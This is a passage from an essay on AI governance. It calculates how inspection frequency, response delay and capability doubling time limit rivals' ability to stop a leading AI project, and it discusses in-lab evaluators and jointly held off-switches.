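The time between inspections is only part of the delay. METR finished collecting evidence for its report on 16 March 2026 and published it on 19 May, 64 days later. Ability grows about 1.4-fold in that time if it doubles every four months and more than 500-fold if it doubles every week. If *I* is the time between inspections, *D* the delay between an inspection and an effective response, and *T* the doubling time, a leader that starts growing just after a clean inspection will have grown by a factor of

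2^((I + D)/T)

before anyone stops it.

Suppose rivals can still stop a leader if it has grown no more than fourfold, or doubled twice, since its last clean inspection. If each doubling takes four months, the rivals have eight months. If they need two months to report and respond, inspectors can visit every six months. If each doubling takes one month, reporting and responding use up all the available time, however often inspectors visit. If each doubling takes a week, the rivals have 14 days, so they would have to respond in about two days, as Hugging Face did, and inspect at least every 12 days.

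Evaluators who work inside a laboratory make *I* very small, a large advantage over visiting inspectors. But negotiating redactions and getting permission to quote employees make *D* longer. A company could agree in advance that certain findings would go to a regulator the same day and be published later. No arrangement announced so far includes this.

The parties could also prepare their response in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, which would let several states together shut down a dangerous project. A working switch would cut the response time from months to minutes, but the parties would have to decide who may use it. If any one of them can use it alone, each can halt a rival's work at will. If all must agree, the party in the lead can veto a shutdown, and Baruch and the Soviet Union could not agree on the same kind of veto in 1946.
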